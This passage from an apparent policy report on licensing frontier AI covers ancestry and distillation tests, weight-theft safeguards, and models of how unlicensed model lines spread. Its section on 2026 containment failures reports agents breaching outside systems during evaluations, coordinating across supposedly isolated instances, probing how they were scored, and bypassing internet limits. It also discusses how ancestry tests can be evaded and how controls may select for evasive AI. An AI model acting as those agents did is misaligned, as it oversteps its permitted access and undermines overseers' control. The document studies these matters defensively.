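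Someone can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that aligns the units first. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after they replaced and retrained any one of its 32 main processing layers. The second test doesn't have the same mathematical guarantee, although its results in their experiments were consistent with one.

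Other tests have less exact error rates, and these rates matter a great deal when an inspector screens many models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an earlier test that needs only a model's outputs. The test identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Suppose an inspector used it on a million public models, of which 100 descended from stolen weights. It would find about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 417 others, so most of the flagged models would not be descendants of stolen weights. The inspector would need a second test of a different kind before accusing anyone.

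Small trials can also make a test look better than it is. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples a model's weights in about two minutes without downloading the whole file. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons. Those results are compatible with a true success rate of 79 percent and a false alarm rate of 2.8 percent. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as "no errors at this scale", and the tool gives no verdict when the evidence is mixed.

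A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model shows why a public authority should run these tests. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) claimed that the model derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. But they also report that the analysis was taken offline and that no neutral party could repeat it.

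### Telling a permitted parent from a forbidden one

A license holder's deployed model and its next frontier model should both descend from the same reserved copy, so a test will show that they are related even if the developer has obeyed the rule. The inspector needs to know whether the new model contains changes made to a deployed model after its release.

The inspector, with access to the reserved copy, can subtract its weights from those of the deployed version and the developer's new model, then compare the two changes. Suppose a model has only two weights, users' fine-tuning moved the deployed version by (3, 0), and the developer's later training moves a model by (0, 4). If the developer started from the reserved copy, the new model's total change is (0, 4), which is at right angles to the users' change, so the cosine similarity is 0. If the developer started from the deployed version,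 the total change is (3, 4), and the similarity is 0.6.

Real models have billions of weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate fine-tuning runs usually change them in nearly unrelated directions. They used this to work out the proportions in which models had been merged. One developer had published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent for a merge of three models, and their method estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. The method needs a list of possible parents, and when they left out a model's true parent, it assigned 44 percent to a grandparent.

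An authority should keep samples from widely copied derivatives. Each sample takes about 1.5 megabytes, so samples from all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would fit in about 4.4 terabytes. At two minutes per sample, a hundred machines could collect them in about 40 days.

If the inspector doesn't know which of two related models came first, a third model from the same family, which Li and colleagues call a witness, can help. Two children usually lie in unrelated directions from their parent, while the parent and one child lie in roughly the same direction from the other child. If the parent is at (0, 0) and the children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0 measured from the parent and 0.71 measured from either child. The model with the lower value is probably the parent.

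This rule picked the right parent in 95.3 percent of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. It can fail if the children learned similar things and so moved in similar directions. Li and colleagues also took the correct answers from developers' declarations, which may contain errors. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 percent. That is too low to justify withdrawing a license, but good enough to decide which training runs to repeat.

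A test can also start from the developer's claim about which parent model a model came from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) checks whether the model's changes fit that claim. In the Llama 3 family, a true claim would score higher than a false one about 98 percent of the time.

### What heavy retraining and distillation do to the tests

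A model's ancestry can remain detectable after extensive further training. Zhu and colleagues still recognized Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2 after training on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2. But *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) warns that many existing methods fail when the later training data differ sharply from the original data, because they partly measure the data a model was trained on. Its own method still worked on Llama 2 descendants trained on as many as 500 billion further tokens.

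These findings don't show how much retraining would hide a frontier model's origin. Changing a model's structure can also defeat a test. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer had made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool did report that the number of layers differed, so an inspector would know to try another method.

If a distilled student starts from random weights, its weights don't descend from its teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher, and so do Thakur and Khoury. Thakur and Khoury's test separated modified copies from distilled students perfectly, but only on small models they had trained themselves. A negative ancestry test therefore can't show an inspector that a developer followed the rule on outputs.

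Tests for distillation look at behavior instead. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They measure how well both versions predict each possible teacher's answers, and look for the teacher whose answers became much easier to predict. If the average error falls from 2.0 to 1.5 on teacher A's answers and from 1.9 to 1.7 on teacher B's, A is the likelier teacher because the error fell by 0.5 for A and only 0.2 for B.

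It is essential to compare the new version with the earlier one. For students of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the new version's error alone never identified the right teacher, but its improvement over the earlier version always did. The controlled tests covered 19 students, with four possible teachers for each. Every student had only one teacher and was distilled in the last stage of its training. Rawat and colleagues leave students with several teachers, or several stages of distillation, to future work.

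A license could make this test easier by requiring developers to keep earlier versions and give inspectors access to those versions' word probabilities. Inspectors using the test would probably still struggle to tell a reserved copy's text from a deployed version's, because the two models are so alike. They would need records of which model wrote each dataset.

An inspector who lacks an earlier version could use the method proposed in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which requires the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or training data. A developer can also mark its model in advance. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a small student model inherited such a mark when only 5 percent of its training examples came from the marked subject. Five other marking schemes failed in every distillation test.

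### Weights that leave without permission

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could move it in four and a half hours. If the company caps outgoing data from the servers that hold the weights at 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer takes 200 days, which leaves time for an alarm to detect it. Storing the weights less precisely could cut the time to 50 days. The cap doesn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

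The company should therefore keep few copies, require two people to approve any transfer and give the inspector a list of every copy. The deployed copies need guarding too, because a thief could start a new line of models from any copy identical to the reserved one.

Ancestry tests can identify stolen weights once someone publishes them. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2. If a thief only sells access to the model, the inspector can test only its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers an exact test, but it needs the original training data and is fairly costly to run. A license holder has that data, so the authority could order the holder to run the test. If the thief uses the model privately, the inspector has nothing to test, and chip reports may be the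 only clue.

### The containment failures of 2026

License holders have to contain AI agents as well as weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

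The attack took place on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to Fortune and OpenAI's technical report. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

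These breaches of containment don't show that anyone started a new line of models. An agent that reaches an outside computer has not necessarily moved its weights there, let alone trained a successor. The July cases also came from tests in which agents were asked to hack, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary training run would go wrong.

A later case comes closer to what a sequestration rule forbids. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed limits on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the reply had become part of the training, another developer's model would have influenced the one being trained without permission. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

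OpenAI and Anthropic published these failures and stopped some of their work, which counts in their favor. But an authority can't assume that a license holder will notice a breach quickly, or before the victim does. A license should require logs that agents can't alter, prompt notice to anyone affected, and unannounced drills in which the inspector sends a harmless signal from inside the test environment and times the company's response. A company that stops 95 percent of attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of stopping all of them in a year with 100 independent attempts.

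### How leaks add up

Some unlicensed lines will appear whatever the authority does. Let *F* be the number of new ones in each period, and let *b* be the average number of lines that each existing line leaves in the next period, counting itself if it survives. If *N* lines exist now, the next period has

*N*(next) = *F* + *bN*

When *b* is below 1, the number of lines settles at *N* = *F*/(1 − *b*), where arrivals balance losses. With ten arrivals per period and *b* at 0.5, it settles at 20.

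| *b* | Lines with 10 arrivals per period | Lines with 5 arrivals per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.2 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Spending on prevention, such as better security and chip reporting, lowers *F*. Spending on cleanup, such as finding unlicensed lines and denying them chips, lowers *b*. Suppose a million dollars can either cut *F* by 10 percent or lower *b* by 0.05. If *b* is 0.2, prevention reduces the total from 12.5 lines to 11.3, while cleanup reduces it to 11.8. If *b* is 0.9, prevention reduces the total from 100 lines to 90, while cleanup reduces it to 67. Cleanup reduces the total more when *b* is above 0.55, and prevention reduces it more when *b* is below that.

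If *b* is above 1, prevention only delays the growth in unlicensed lines, so the authority has to bring *b* below 1 however much it spends on prevention. With *b* at 1.2 and ten arrivals per period, an authority that starts with no unlicensed lines will have 1,000 after about 17 periods. Cutting arrivals to one per period delays this to about period 29. Even if arrivals stop completely, 20 existing lines become 124 after ten more periods.

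Nobody appears to have measured *b* for AI models, and it can't be worked out from published family trees. The Granite tree that Laufer and colleagues reconstructed has 147 models, and every model except the founder is the child of another. The average is therefore 146/147, or about 0.99 children per model, but any tree of that size has the same average, whether it is growing or dying out.

An authority could estimate *b* from yearly counts. If it finds 40 unlicensed lines one year and 46 the next, and 10 of the 46 are new arrivals, *b* is (46 − 10)/40 = 0.9. Missing half the lines wouldn't bias the estimate if the authority missed the same share of each kind. But mistaking a successor for a new arrival would make the estimate too low, so its accuracy depends on the ancestry tests. With so few lines, the estimate could also vary a lot from year to year by chance.

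### Whether imperfect control selects for escape

Because *b* is an average, it can hide a few lines that are unusually good at evading controls. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues claim that any imperfect control of reproduction will "select most strongly for traits that enable escape from that control". Bacteria that survive an antibiotic pass on their resistance, as do pests that survive a pesticide.

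If controls eliminate 90 percent of ordinary variants in each round but only 50 percent of an evasive variant, the ratio of evasive to ordinary variants grows fivefold each round. An evasive variant that starts as one in a million would make up about two-thirds of the survivors after nine rounds.

This result requires variants to differ in how well they escape, their successors to inherit the difference, and enough rounds of copying to follow. The model's traits must also affect which variants escape. If a thief takes whatever is on a badly guarded server, an evasive model is no more likely to get out than an obedient one. Evasion may also have drawbacks. If the evasive variant attracts only a sixth as many users willing to copy it, its odds shrink by a sixth each round despite its fivefold advantage in escaping.

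Evasive variants can make up a growing share of all lines even as their number falls. Suppose every line would leave 1.5 successors without controls. The controls in the example reduce this to 0.15 for ordinary lines and 0.75 for evasive ones, so the evasive share rises every round, but both kinds die out. If every line would instead leave 4 successors without controls, evasive lines leave 2 with the controls and spread. Imperfect control can work if it keeps *b* below 1 even for the most evasive variants.

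That gives an authority a more realistic aim than perfection, but AI makes it harder to achieve. According to the HUN-REN release, AI systems could improve by design without waiting for random mutations. A population of 1,000 evasive lines with *b* at 0.75 takes about 24 rounds to shrink to one, and in any of those rounds someone, or a capable agent, might find a better way around the controls. This is possible but has not yet been observed, and even Müller and colleagues don't attribute the self-copying seen to date to evolution.

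Similar selection can occur inside a licensed company. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models have a dangerous fault, and the company's tests catch 8 of them. Only 2 of the remaining 92 are faulty, which is an improvement, but the tests can't detect either fault. If the company builds the next generation from one of those two and runs the same tests, they will miss the fault again. The authority should therefore vary its tests and keep some secret from developers.

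### Warning signs

Most of these signs could have either an innocent or a worrying explanation, so the first response should usually help determine which is right.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A company has bought more chips than its sites hold | Storage, resale or an undeclared site | Inspect the sites and trace the missing chips |
| An unlicensed customer's chips exchange data heavily for weeks | Scientific computing or unlicensed training | Ask what the chips are doing, and stop any frontier run |
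| The reserved copy's hash has changed | Damaged storage or tampering | Halt training from it and restore a verified copy |
| A new licensed model shares changes with a public derivative | Similar training data or a forbidden parent | Repeat the first training interval and a random sample of others |
| A new model predicts a rival's answers far better than its predecessor did | Shared web text or distillation | Examine the training data and who supplied it |
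| A public model descends from weights that nobody published | Theft or a leak by staff | Secure the remaining copies and test what the model can do |
| An agent contacts an outside system | A badly configured test or deliberate evasion | Stop the run, save the logs, warn those affected and check the training data |
| The estimate of *b* approaches 1 | Easier copying, weaker cleanup or better detection of old lines | Recheck the counts, then move money from prevention to cleanup |
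| Escaped lines share a trait that is rare in licensed models | A common ancestor or selection for escape | Test their ancestry, and change the control they evade |
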